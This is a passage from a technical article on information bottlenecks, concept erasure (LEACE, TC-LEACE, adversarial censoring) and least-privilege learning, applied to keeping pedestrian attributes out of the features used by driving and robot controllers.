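The bottleneck doubled the error in familiar conditions and greatly reduced it in most unfamiliar ones. It did better with six of the seven walls. But with two of them it still missed by more than a metre, so the controller had not stopped responding to the wall. (For one of the two, the paper prints 0.166 metres, but the cost beside it implies about 1.66.)

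A possible reason is that the objective penalizes only information about the state, which in this task contains just the positions and velocities of the robot and the ball. The wall is not part of the state, so passing on details of it incurs no penalty. Similarly, if engineers defined the state at the crossing as everyone's position and speed, a controller could receive a pedestrian's ethnicity without penalty, except where ethnicity correlated with position or speed. The objective would have to penalize information about the picture to cover everything in it.

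A third experiment, in which a robot arm lifted a mug, fits this interpretation. The mug's angle matters little for lifting, but it was part of the state, so the information penalty applied to it. When Pacelli and Majumdar tested the arm on angles beyond those in training, failures rose from 9.4 to 13.2 per cent with the bottleneck and from 10.7 to 18.2 per cent without it. Position does matter for lifting, and when they moved the mug to unfamiliar positions, both controllers failed more than a third of the time.

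### A limit that a network can train on

Mutual information is hard to compute for images, because it depends on how often each possible message occurs across all images. Pacelli and Majumdar trained extra networks to estimate it. Their estimates tend to be too low, but their robustness guarantee requires a value at least as high as the true one. A low estimate also can't serve as a privacy limit, since the channel may carry more information than estimated.

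The variational bound of Alemi and colleagues can overestimate how much information the encoder's message carries about the image, but it never underestimates it. For each number in the message, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the network draws the number at random from the distribution they define. This noise limits the information because two images whose distributions overlap can produce the same message.

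Next they choose a reference distribution *r*(*z*) that is the same for every image, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. An encoder whose messages always followed *r* would transmit nothing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. If *p*(*z*|*x*) is the distribution of messages for one image and *p*(*z*) is the distribution over all images, then

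average of KL( *p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*) ) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + KL( *p*(*z*) ‖ *r*(*z*) )

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is never smaller than the mutual information. It is also easy to compute. For one number it equals, in bits,

(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²) / (2 ln 2)

The penalty is zero for a number with mean 0 and spread 1, and 1.18 bits for one with mean 1 and spread 0.5. The network can reduce the penalty by moving the mean towards zero or by adding noise, but training counteracts these changes where they make the prediction worse. The total training error is the prediction error plus *β* times this penalty.

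Alemi and colleagues found that a learned bottleneck reduced errors in classifying handwritten digits from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent. The best results came when the channel carried roughly 10 to 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Some of the excess may arise because the measurement is an upper bound, but the best classifier probably still used a much wider channel than the task required. The spare capacity could carry information about the handwriting or, in another task, about the person.

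Driving involves a long series of decisions, so the period that an information limit covers also matters. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) sets one limit for a whole episode. The controller learns to predict its next message from the previous message and action, and only what it fails to predict counts toward the limit. Training therefore favors actions that lead to predictable situations. For example, a driver limited to few bits would keep a larger distance from the car in front, because tailgating requires close attention. At the same number of bits, the method earned up to five times as much reward as a bottleneck applied to each observation separately.

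### BevAD: fewer tokens for a driving planner

Two experiments from 2026 tested bottlenecks in much larger systems. The first is in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* by Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, who built a driving system called BevAD. It combines images from six cameras into a map-like grid of 100 by 100 cells around the car. Each cell supplies a token, a list of learned numbers, and the planner can use all 10,000 tokens.

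They narrowed this channel in two ways. A mask hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side. A second step merged square patches of cells into single tokens, using a learned projection to keep each token from growing. They then tested each version on 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator.

| Tokens | Routes completed successfully | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (full grid) | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
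| 6,000 (mask only) | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 (2 × 2 patches) | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 (4 × 4 patches) | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 (5 × 5 patches) | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Holtz and colleagues think the planner with the full grid had memorised landmarks in the training data, a form of causal confusion. Its attention peaked sharply on distant, hidden or irrelevant cells. In one scene it attended strongly to a red traffic light but drove through it anyway. They add that such networks have trouble finding the relevant item in a long list. The best evidence for their account comes from a planner trained on the full grid and given the mask only during testing. Its success rate rose from 36.4 to 41.4 per cent, so some of what it had learned to take from the edges of the grid was harming its performance.

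The path error barely changes between the first and fourth rows, although success rises by 21 points. An engineer who tested the planners only on recordings would have seen no reason to narrow the channel. At 240 tokens both measures get worse. Holtz and colleagues don't explain why, but each token now summarises 25 cells instead of 16, so the planner probably loses detail it needs for steering.

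The planner's success depends on more than the number of tokens it receives. When Holtz and colleagues built a coarse grid from the start instead of compressing a fine one, the planner again received 375 tokens but succeeded on only 40.4 per cent of routes. A coarse grid samples the camera images more sparsely and can miss fine details before the network can select among them.

It also left the planner without a second source of information. In the successful version, the planner chooses a rough path from the 375 tokens, then refines it using the original fine cells near that path. This bypass makes BevAD a weak example of how to limit information about pedestrians, since a person at the kerb stands close to the planned path. A designer who wanted that limit would have to remove the bypass.

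The benefit was smaller on real recordings, where removing the patches lowered the score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 86.6 to 85.6. Compression also did not eliminate causal confusion. The final BevAD, with more training data and a different kind of planner, succeeded on 72.7 per cent of the simulated routes, but it ran red lights in 19 per cent of its failures, in one case just after pedestrians had finished crossing.

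### CoRP: a hard limit against a price

The second experiment compares a limit on tokens with a penalty on bits. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoRP, a small controller for robot arms. A DINOv2 encoder divides each camera view into 256 patches and computes a token for each. A second component then condenses these into 48 tokens using 48 learned queries, each of which collects information from across the view. The robot's written instruction adjusts the queries, so different instructions draw different details from the same picture. The part that generates actions receives visual information only through these 48 tokens.

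The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks and 50 trials per task. In the Goal suite, every task starts from the same scene, and only the instruction identifies the task. Chen and colleagues ran the controller with 48 or all 256 tokens, and with or without a variational penalty on each token.

| Visual input per camera | All four suites | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|
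| All 256 tokens | 83.2% | 55.8% |
| All 256 tokens, with price | 77.8% | 33.6% |
| 48 tokens | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| 48 tokens, with price | 75.9% | 33.0% |

To find out why, Chen and colleagues kept the picture fixed and swapped the instruction for another task's. The 48 tokens changed by 49.7 per cent, measured by their size, whereas the full set changed by only 5.4 per cent. With the full set, the action generator had to identify the objects relevant to the instruction. Adding the penalty to the 48 tokens reduced the change to 13.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues reason that the penalty pushes every token towards the same bell curve, regardless of which details the instruction requires. With all 256 tokens and the penalty, a classifier could still identify the robot's assigned Goal task from the visual features 99.9 per cent of the time, but the robot completed the task only a third of the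 time because it had lost the fine detail needed to do so.

This result is strong evidence against one setting of the variational bottleneck, but weaker evidence against the method. Chen and colleagues report only one penalty weight, 4 × 10⁻⁸, and one random seed for training. The digit experiment showed that a variational bottleneck's success depends heavily on this weight, and a lower one might have preserved the detail. In principle, the training error for actions should also protect whatever the actions need, since losing it increases that error. That didn't happen here, which suggests that training can't be relied on to find the right balance on its own.

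A compressed channel may also require retraining the encoder that feeds it. When Chen and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the other parts, average performance fell from 97.0 to 77.2 per cent. A company that bought an encoder it could not retrain might therefore lose a good deal of performance by adding a bottleneck.

### Whether a bottleneck removes the right things

Neither experiment measured whether the narrower channel reveals less about people. CoRP's tasks involve household objects, and Holtz and colleagues measured only driving. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on CoRP's tokens, but it predicted the robot's actions. Training a probe to detect labelled pedestrians instead would answer the question for a driving system.

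What arithmetic can show is which attributes fit through a channel of a given size.

| Attribute | Bits |
|---|---|
| Identity, one of 10,000 equally likely people | 13.3 |
| Identity, one of 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Ethnicity, four groups of equal size | 2.0 |
| Sex, two groups of equal size | 1.0 |
| Child or adult, one in ten a child | 0.5 |

A tight limit on bits therefore excludes identity long before it excludes sex or age. Suppose the channel can send only 32 different messages about a pedestrian, which is 5 bits. An observer who has to name one person out of 1,000 can be right for at most 32 of them, or 3.2 per cent, but the same 32 messages can encode sex, ethnicity and age group together. The limit would have to be well under one bit to exclude a two-valued attribute by size alone, and the controller could then hardly tell where the pedestrian is. Placing someone in one of 100 positions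 takes 6.6 bits, one of ten speeds takes 3.3, and whether they mean to cross takes up to 1. The total is about 11 bits, which is enough to identify one person in 1,000 if the network used them for that instead.

Even the protection for identity depends on how the designer sets the limit. Mutual information is an average, so a channel with an average of 5 bits could identify 450 of the 1,000 people exactly and send one identical message for all the others. A per-frame limit also lets information build up over time. One bit per frame adds up to ten bits in ten frames, and a pedestrian stays in a car's view for longer than that. A limit for the whole encounter, like the one that Eysenbach and colleagues set, prevents this buildup.

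Limiting the number of tokens is different from limiting the number of bits, because each token can hold many bits. CoRP uses 48 tokens per camera, each with 768 numbers, for a total of 36,864 numbers. At 16 bits each, these can hold about 590,000 bits. Song and Shmatikov's attacker needed only 64 numbers to pick the right person out of 500 for a third of the pictures. Limiting the tokens to 375, as BevAD does, or 48, as CoRP does, seems to help because the controller has less to search through, but it sets no useful limit on what the controller could learn about a person.

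Even if size alone won't keep out sex or ethnicity, training might drop them because they don't help with the task. A theorem in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) supports this idea. It shows that among all representations that keep everything relevant to the task, the one with the least information about the image is also the least sensitive to nuisances, which are factors that affect the image but have no bearing on the task. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) extends the result to control and recommends reducing information as easier than building in insensitivity to each nuisance by hand.

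But an attribute counts as a nuisance only if it is unrelated to the target. When the target is the action of a biased driver, ethnicity helps to predict it, so a representation that keeps everything relevant has to keep ethnicity. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that ethnicity is removed, and whether it is depends on how heavily training penalizes the information the representation keeps.

If the first car's stopping rates in the Portland experiment (55.6 and 48.8 per cent) were the true ones and the groups were equal in size, a pedestrian's race would give about 0.003 bits of information about the driver's action and take 1 bit to send. The bottleneck would then remove race altogether, even in a blurred form, if the weight *β* on each bit sent were above about 0.005. If one pedestrian in 1,000 carried a white cane and drivers always stopped for them, reporting the cane would take only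 0.011 bits on average, because it is nearly always absent, and would give 0.0009 bits about the action. That is 0.08 bits about the action for each bit sent, about 25 times the ratio for race. Setting *β* to 0.01 would therefore drop race and keep the cane, as a designer would want.

The same penalty of 0.01 per bit would not remove group information for a more biased driver. The driver in the proxy example yielded to 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, so each bit sent about the group gives 0.035 bits about the action, which exceeds the penalty. Removing the group information would take a penalty of about 0.05, which in theory would still preserve information about the cane. However, trained networks lose useful information at much lower penalties than the theory predicts. In digit classification, each bit sent about the label gives a full bit about the correct answer,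 so the label should survive any penalty below 1, but Alemi and colleagues' classifier began to fail at about 0.01.

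## Erasing chosen attributes from shared features

A bottleneck isn't trained specifically to remove a pedestrian's ethnicity, so that information may remain in the features. Engineers who know which attribute they want to remove can instead erase it from the features and leave the rest for every task that shares the encoder. Researchers call this concept erasure. One approach trains the encoder against a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the features. Another leaves the encoder unchanged and applies a calculated correction to its output.

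### Training against an opponent

Adversarial censoring trains three networks together. The encoder *E* turns a picture *x* into features *z*. The classifier *C* predicts the task label *y* from *z*, and the discriminator *D* tries to predict the sensitive attribute *s* from the same features. The objective is

min<sub>*E*,*C*</sub> max<sub>*D*</sub> average of [ *γ* log *p*(*s*|*z*) − log *p*(*y*|*z*) ]

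The first term rises as the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the true attribute. If the attribute is identity among 500 people and the discriminator gives the right person a probability of one half, the logarithm is −0.7. If it gives all 500 the same probability, the logarithm is −6.2. The discriminator is trained to raise this term and the encoder to lower it. The second term is the ordinary task error, which the encoder and classifier are both trained to reduce, and *γ* sets the weight of hiding the attribute relative to doing the task.

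Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of their overlearned networks in this way. They then trained a new attacker on the censored features.

| Task | Task accuracy, before and after | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, before and after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (FaceScrub) | 98.77%, 97.90% | Identity | 33.65%, 30.23% | 1.42% |
| Gender (UTKFace) | 90.38%, 90.15% | Race | 62.18%, 53.28% | 42.52% |
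| Indoor or outdoor | 91.41%, 90.84% | Kind of place | 31.03%, 12.56% | 1.37% |
| Age of Twitter user | 76.22%, 57.97% | Author | 38.46%, 34.27% | 6.93% |

Censoring worked fairly well for places and hardly at all for identity. On Twitter, it lowered task accuracy by 18 points and gave about four points of protection. Earlier researchers had reported much better protection, but they tested it with a linear classifier, which is weaker than the discriminator the encoder was trained against. Song and Shmatikov's attacker had the same design as the discriminator and the advantage of training on an encoder that had stopped changing.

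A stronger attack later identified people in 40.37 per cent of the censored FaceScrub pictures, more than the simpler attack had managed on uncensored features. Censoring had mostly made identity harder to find without removing it. On FaceScrub, raising *γ* damaged the gender task and lowered the attacker's accuracy only slightly or not at all. On UTKFace, the attacker's accuracy rose. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham likewise write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) that adversarial methods often erase a concept incompletely and can be unstable to train.

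Censoring one layer also leaves information in the others. After moderate censoring of the last layer, Song and Shmatikov could still build an identity classifier on an earlier layer that beat one trained from scratch by more than seven points. An engineer who attached a new planner to that earlier layer would bypass the censoring without noticing. Censoring the first layer mostly prevented such reuse, but at full strength it lowered accuracy at predicting gender by 45 points, leaving the network close to guessing.

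They had more success with an information-theoretic version, which adds a penalty on information about *s* to the bottleneck objective. It cut identity inference to 10.61 per cent and left gender accuracy at 97.66 per cent. However, increasing the penalty on *s* did not reduce inference on three of the datasets, while increasing the general penalty on information about the picture reduced it on all of them, so the bottleneck may account for most of the reduction. The method also lowered accuracy on a harder task, naming the people in photo albums, from 77.34 to 29.64 per cent.

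### Equal averages

Linear erasure does not require training against an adversary, and its guarantee can be proved. A linear predictor's average score for a group is its weighted sum of the group's average features, so if two groups have identical average features, every linear predictor gives them the same average score.

Such a predictor can't beat a constant guess. The usual training losses are convex, so each group's average loss is at least as high as the loss at its average score. Both groups have the same average score, so always predicting that score would never increase the loss. Conversely, if the groups' averages differ, some linear predictor does better than a constant.

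Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues turned this into a formula in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible, measured by the average squared change:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *Σ*<sup>1/2</sup> *P* *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup> (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is one person's features and *μ* is the average over everyone. The covariance matrix *Σ* describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup> rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* then keeps only the part along the direction in which the groups' averages differ. *Σ*<sup>1/2</sup> returns that part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from *x*.

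For a yes-or-no attribute the formula becomes simpler. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the research group behind the method, shows that the covariance between the features and such an attribute is a multiple of *δ*, the difference between the two groups' average features. It follows that

*r*(*x*) = *x* − [ *δ*<sup>T</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>(*x* − *μ*) / *δ*<sup>T</sup>*Σ*<sup>−1</sup>*δ* ] *δ*

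The expression in square brackets is a single number that measures how strongly this person's features point towards one group, and the formula subtracts *δ* multiplied by that number.

#### An example with two features

Suppose a perception module passes on two numbers about each pedestrian. The first is 1 if the person is about to cross and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The groups are the same size, but because of where the company recorded its data, 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B were about to cross.

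The overall average *μ* is (0.5, 0.5). Group A averages (0.8, 1) and group B averages (0.2, 0), so *δ* is (0.6, 1). Each feature has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.15. With these values, the number in square brackets comes to *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5, and the erased features are

( *x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.6 (*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.5), 0.5 )

| About to cross | Group | Share of people | Before | After LEACE |
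|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Yes | B | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| No | A | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| No | B | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

The second number is now the same for everyone. Deleting it would have left the first number as a proxy, with an average of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. LEACE also adjusts the first number, so its average is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.5 in group A and 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.5 in group B.

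Yet anyone who has the table can still tell every person's group from the first number, since −0.3 and 0.7 mean A and 0.3 and 1.3 mean B. This takes a nonlinear rule, because the groups alternate along the line. But even a single cut-off that assigns everyone below zero to group A and everyone else to group B is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers average loss rather than accuracy.

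### What the guarantee leaves out

Linear erasure often reduces accuracy on other tasks only slightly. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's features of online biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

But the guarantee applies only to linear predictors, and only on the data used to calculate the correction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both limits in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using four general-purpose encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance level), as guaranteed. On photographs of other people, a new linear probe averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, and a small neural network averaged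 between 0.863 and 0.903.

More data would reduce what a linear reader can still recover after erasure. He and colleagues roughly estimate that a linear reader of 768 features could reach at most about 0.65 on new people if the eraser had been fitted on 10,000 people split evenly between the groups, and about 0.55 with 100,000. A driving planner is a nonlinear network, though, so LEACE offers no guarantee about what the planner can recover, and more data would not fix that. In a similar way, Sharma's classifiers could partly rebuild a deleted age signal from related features.

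A variant called Oracle LEACE uses each person's true label while erasing, which allows an even smaller change to the features. EleutherAI warns against training a deep network on the result. In preliminary experiments, such networks often predicted the attribute better than before erasure, because the correction depends on the label and so carries information about it. He et al. found the same effect on chest X-rays with an earlier privacy method that works in essentially the same way. With one encoder, the method raised a neural network's AUROC for the attribute being hidden from 0.803 to 0.946 among patients with the same diagnosis. Ordinary LEACE uses only the features when erasing, so it cannot add information about the attribute.

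Some newer methods try to stop nonlinear models from recovering the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the features in many small steps and track how much usefulness is lost at each step. They find that less is lost with features from more capable models, which separate different properties more cleanly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to make the features independent of the attribute and a decoder to rebuild the original features from the result plus the attribute. Exact independence would prevent any model from recovering the attribute from the encoded features, but a trained network only approximates it, and even exact independence runs into the next problem.

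### When the task and the attribute are correlated

In the worked example, the groups were still easy to tell apart after LEACE among people about to cross. Before erasure they differed by 1 on the second feature, and now they differ by 0.6 on the first, at 0.7 and 1.3. He and colleagues prove that whenever the task label and the attribute are correlated, an eraser that equalises the groups' averages over the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same task label.

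To prove this, let *β* be the share of group A that is about to cross minus the corresponding share of group B, a difference of 0.6 in the example. Take a linear score whose average is the same for both groups among people who are about to cross, and also among people who aren't. Let *g* be the first average minus the second. Because a larger share of group A is about to cross, its average score is higher than group B's by *βg*. Erasure has made the two groups' averages equal, so *βg* is zero. Since *β* isn't zero, *g* must be, and the score is useless for the task. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear scores, with whole distributions in place of averages, when an eraser makes the features fully independent of the attribute.

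If *β* is zero, the conflict disappears, but the attribute may still be readable. For example, a feature that equals 1 when exactly one of the two labels is 1 can carry no information about the group on its own, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the group from it.

Erasure also makes some pairs of pedestrians harder to tell apart and others easier. In the example, people about to cross originally scored 1 higher than people who weren't. After LEACE, a member of group A who is about to cross scores only 0.4 higher than a member of group B who isn't, while a member of group B who is about to cross scores 1.6 higher than a member of group A who isn't. The first combination makes up 64 per cent of all pairs and the second 4 per cent. With realistic noise in the features, a linear controller would make most of its new mistakes by confusing group A pedestrians who are about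 to cross with group B pedestrians who aren't.

#### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues checked this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, so it shows that the patient has had treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without, so *β* was about 0.77. The AUROCs below are for RAD-DINO, the encoder trained on chest X-rays.

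| | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, strongest attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear reader's score by 0.176, with most of the loss on the pairs that the theory predicts. The reader's AUROC for telling treated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while its AUROC for untreated ones fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The eraser was meant to protect patients with tubes, but it made their collapsed lungs harder to detect than those of untreated patients.

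The erased features would also have passed two common audits. A linear probe on the fitting data scored 0.5. An attacker who saw only the features scored 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the true diagnosis alone, so the features seemed to reveal nothing extra. The leak appears only in comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. A company auditing a driving encoder would likewise have to compare people who are all about to cross, or all standing still.

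#### Changing the target

TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the groups' averages separately within each task label. It uses the same formula, but *P* covers both the direction in which the groups differ among people with label 1 and the corresponding direction for label 0. Once calculated, the correction can be applied to everyone without knowing their labels.

In the two-feature example, TC-LEACE leaves the first number unchanged and replaces the second with the share of group A in the person's category, which is 0.8 for people about to cross and 0.2 for everyone else. An observer can still infer a person's likely group from whether they are about to cross, which some researchers call fundamental leakage, but the features reveal nothing more about the group.

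On the X-rays, TC-LEACE cut the linear reader's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It leaked about as much as LEACE within each diagnosis, or slightly more with the two other encoders, so most of its benefit is restored usefulness. The strongest attacker still scored 0.767, well above guessing.

The results on faces are more modest. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of labels from CelebA, such as detecting a smile while erasing high cheekbones. LEACE left between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of the original leakage within task labels, depending on the encoder. TC-LEACE roughly halved the part of the linear reader's loss that comes from comparing people in different groups, from an average of 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but this did not meet the statistical standard they had set in advance. The gain came almost entirely from the most strongly correlated third of the pairs. In the most weakly correlated third,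 TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE.

This helps to judge how much the conflict matters at a crossing. If the task label is whether a driver yielded, *β* is the gap between the groups' yielding rates. The first car's gap in the Portland experiment was 0.07, which would fall in the middle third of the CelebA pairs, where the choice of eraser made almost no difference. The biased driver in the proxy example, with a gap of 0.2, would fall in the top third. For most plausible attributes of pedestrians, the larger problem is probably that a nonlinear model can still recover the attribute after linear erasure. On the X-rays the neural network lost only 0.021 to LEACE, so linear erasure would barely reduce a nonlinear planner's performance and would provide little protection.

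The choice of task label matters more than the choice between the two erasers. If the label is whether the pedestrian was about to cross, TC-LEACE aims to make people about to cross look alike to the controller whatever their group, which is what a designer would want. But if the label is whether the recorded driver yielded, TC-LEACE preserves the driver's bias because it counts as part of the task.

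### Removing identity

Identity takes up many directions in the features because people differ in many ways, whereas a yes-or-no attribute takes up one. George and colleagues estimated the identity directions from 320 people with 20 photographs each. They averaged each person's features, so that differences in pose and lighting largely cancelled out, and subtracted the average over everyone. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions by how much the people's averages differed along them. Deleting the top 192 of CLIP's 512 directions is a fixed correction that takes less than a millisecond to apply.

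They tested it on photographs of other people from two collections. The figures are the share of true pairs the linear probe recognised at the same target of one false match in 10,000.

| Encoder | CelebA, before and after | VGGFace2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8%, 13.0% | 14.1%, 2.3% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7%, 4.4% | 1.6%, 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8%, 2.8% | 5.6%, 0.5% |

George and colleagues' description of the result as "near-chance" is too generous for CLIP on CelebA, since chance at this setting would be about 0.01 per cent. The measurements are also unstable. In a separate experiment on the same collection, CLIP started at 7.3 per cent and fell to 3.5. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, partly because a correction calculated on one collection usually also worked on the other.

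A small neural network recognised 26.9 per cent of the CelebA pairs from CLIP's original features and 0.5 per cent after the correction. The drop is weak evidence that the correction stops nonlinear readers, because the linear probe still recognised 13.0 per cent from the corrected features. A neural network should be able to do at least as well as a linear probe, so the low score here reflects how the network was trained more than what the features contain. George and colleagues claim no protection against stronger nonlinear attacks.

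The features remained useful for recognising everyday objects. On ImageNet, a standard test of this, linear classifiers kept 99 per cent of their accuracy with DINOv2, all of it with CLIP and 93.5 per cent with DINOv3. However, object recognition is an easy test for a correction that targets faces. Nobody has measured whether removing identity also removes information about build and posture that a planner may need.

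### Someone has to write the list

Every method here needs examples labelled with whatever it removes. Censoring uses them to train the discriminator, and LEACE uses them to calculate the groups' averages. TC-LEACE needs examples labelled for both the task and the attribute, with enough in every combination. In the X-ray data, only about 100 images per calculation showed a tube and no pneumothorax. Patients without a pneumothorax were also the group in which a linear attacker did better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE.

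The list of attributes to erase can be long, since erasing each yes-or-no attribute removes only one or two of several hundred directions. But it can't include attributes that nobody thought of, as was once the case with race in X-rays, or that the labelled data lacks. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers, for example, were trained on data from a single race, so a censor would have had no second race to compare.

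Collecting the labels is also a problem. To erase religion from its cars' features, a company would first have to find out the religion of thousands of pedestrians and store it with their pictures.

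## Why useful features always reveal something more

If a company's features contained only what the task requires, it wouldn't need a list of attributes to erase. Several research groups had proposed this standard as a form of least privilege for learned features, but nobody had defined it precisely. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal definition and proved that, for many tasks, useful features can't fully meet it.

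In their setting, people send features of their photographs to an online service for one purpose, such as checking their identity, and the service may try to infer other things about them. A driving controller is a different kind of recipient, but the definitions are easier to follow with a snooping service in mind.

### Utility, gain and fundamental leakage

Stadler and colleagues measure everything by guessing. Let *X* be the picture, *Z* the features and *Y* the correct label for the task. Someone without the features does best by always naming the most common label. The utility of the features is

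log₂ ( chance of guessing *Y* from *Z* / chance of guessing *Y* without *Z* )

Utility rises by one bit each time the chance of guessing correctly doubles. For a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, utility can't exceed 1 bit, because that chance can only double once, from 50 to 100 per cent.

The service has to learn the label, so it also learns whatever the label gives away. This is the task's fundamental leakage, which TC-LEACE left in place. In the two-feature example used for LEACE, an observer who knows only whether someone is about to cross can guess the person's group correctly 80 per cent of the time instead of 50. No choice of features can reduce this leakage while keeping the output accurate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) similarly distinguishes what predictions reveal from what features add. It notes that an attacker who sees only aggregated predictions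 can't reliably assign attributes to individuals. Aggregation doesn't help a car, which needs a prediction about the person in front of it.

The observer's gain on another attribute *S* counts only what the features add to the label:

log₂ ( chance of guessing *S* from *Z* and *Y* / chance of guessing *S* from *Y* alone )

Features satisfy least privilege with parameter *γ* if this gain is at most *γ* for every possible attribute. When *γ* is zero, the features reveal nothing beyond what the label reveals.

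The largest gain over all attributes is called maximal leakage. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) developed this measure in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* for designers who don't know what an observer wants to learn. Mutual information is an average, so it can hide the exact identification of a few people. One of the paper's examples shows that it can even rank two messages the wrong way round. In a version of that example with 256 equally likely pedestrians, the first message identifies 32 of them exactly and is the same for everyone else, while the second only places each person in one of four equal groups. The mutual information is 1.17 bits for the first message and 2 bits for the second, yet an observer can pick the right person 12.9 per cent of the time from the first and 1.6 per cent from the second. Maximal leakage ranks them more sensibly, at 5.04 bits for the first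 and 2 for the second.

### The theorem

Stadler and colleagues prove that if every label has some chance, however small, of being right for every picture, then features with utility above *γ* can't satisfy least privilege with parameter *γ*. An observer who already knows the task label will always gain more than *γ* on some attribute by seeing the features. Only features unrelated to the picture can achieve a *γ* of zero.

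The assumption is reasonable for matters of opinion, such as whether a face is smiling. It is also reasonable for a pedestrian's intention, since two people may stand at a kerb in the same way but only one of them may cross.

The proof rests on a formula from Issa and colleagues. For an observer who doesn't know the label, maximal leakage is

log₂ Σ<sub>*z*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*z*|*x*)

Maximal leakage depends on a sum over the possible feature values. For each value *z*, the sum includes the probability of *z* given the picture most likely to produce it. If the observer already knows the label, only pictures that could have that label are considered. Under the assumption that every picture could have any label, this excludes no pictures, so knowing the label doesn't reduce the worst-case leakage. Utility can never exceed maximal leakage, because the label is one of the things an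 observer could try to guess. If maximal leakage is at most *γ*, utility is also at most *γ*.

The formula also shows that real features leak far more than the theorem guarantees. If a network always computes the same features from the same picture, every term in the sum is 1, and maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of different feature values. A network that gives each of a million pictures its own embedding therefore has a maximal leakage of about 20 bits, while the theorem's lower bound for a yes-or-no task is at most 1 bit.

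### Four pictures

Suppose there are four equally likely pictures, two of people leaning towards the road and two of people standing back. The label is 1 if the person then crosses, which happens with probability 0.9 for the leaning pair and 0.1 for the other pair. The feature reveals only which pair a picture belongs to, which seems to be about as little as a useful feature can reveal.

Guesses of the label are right 90 per cent of the time with the feature and 50 per cent without it, so utility is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. The feature has two values, so maximal leakage is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. By the theorem, some attribute must therefore become twice as likely to be guessed correctly, even by an observer who already knows whether the person crossed.

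To build that attribute, we divide the people who crossed into ten equal classes. Since 90 per cent of them leaned, nine classes contain only people who leaned and the tenth contains those who stood back. We divide the people who didn't cross in the same way, with nine classes for those who stood back and one for those who leaned.

An observer who knows only that someone crossed has to guess among ten equally likely classes, and is right with probability 0.1. Adding the feature narrows the class to nine equally likely possibilities 90 per cent of the time and identifies it exactly the other 10 per cent. The probability of a correct guess is then 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, double what it was without the feature.

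### How far the result reaches

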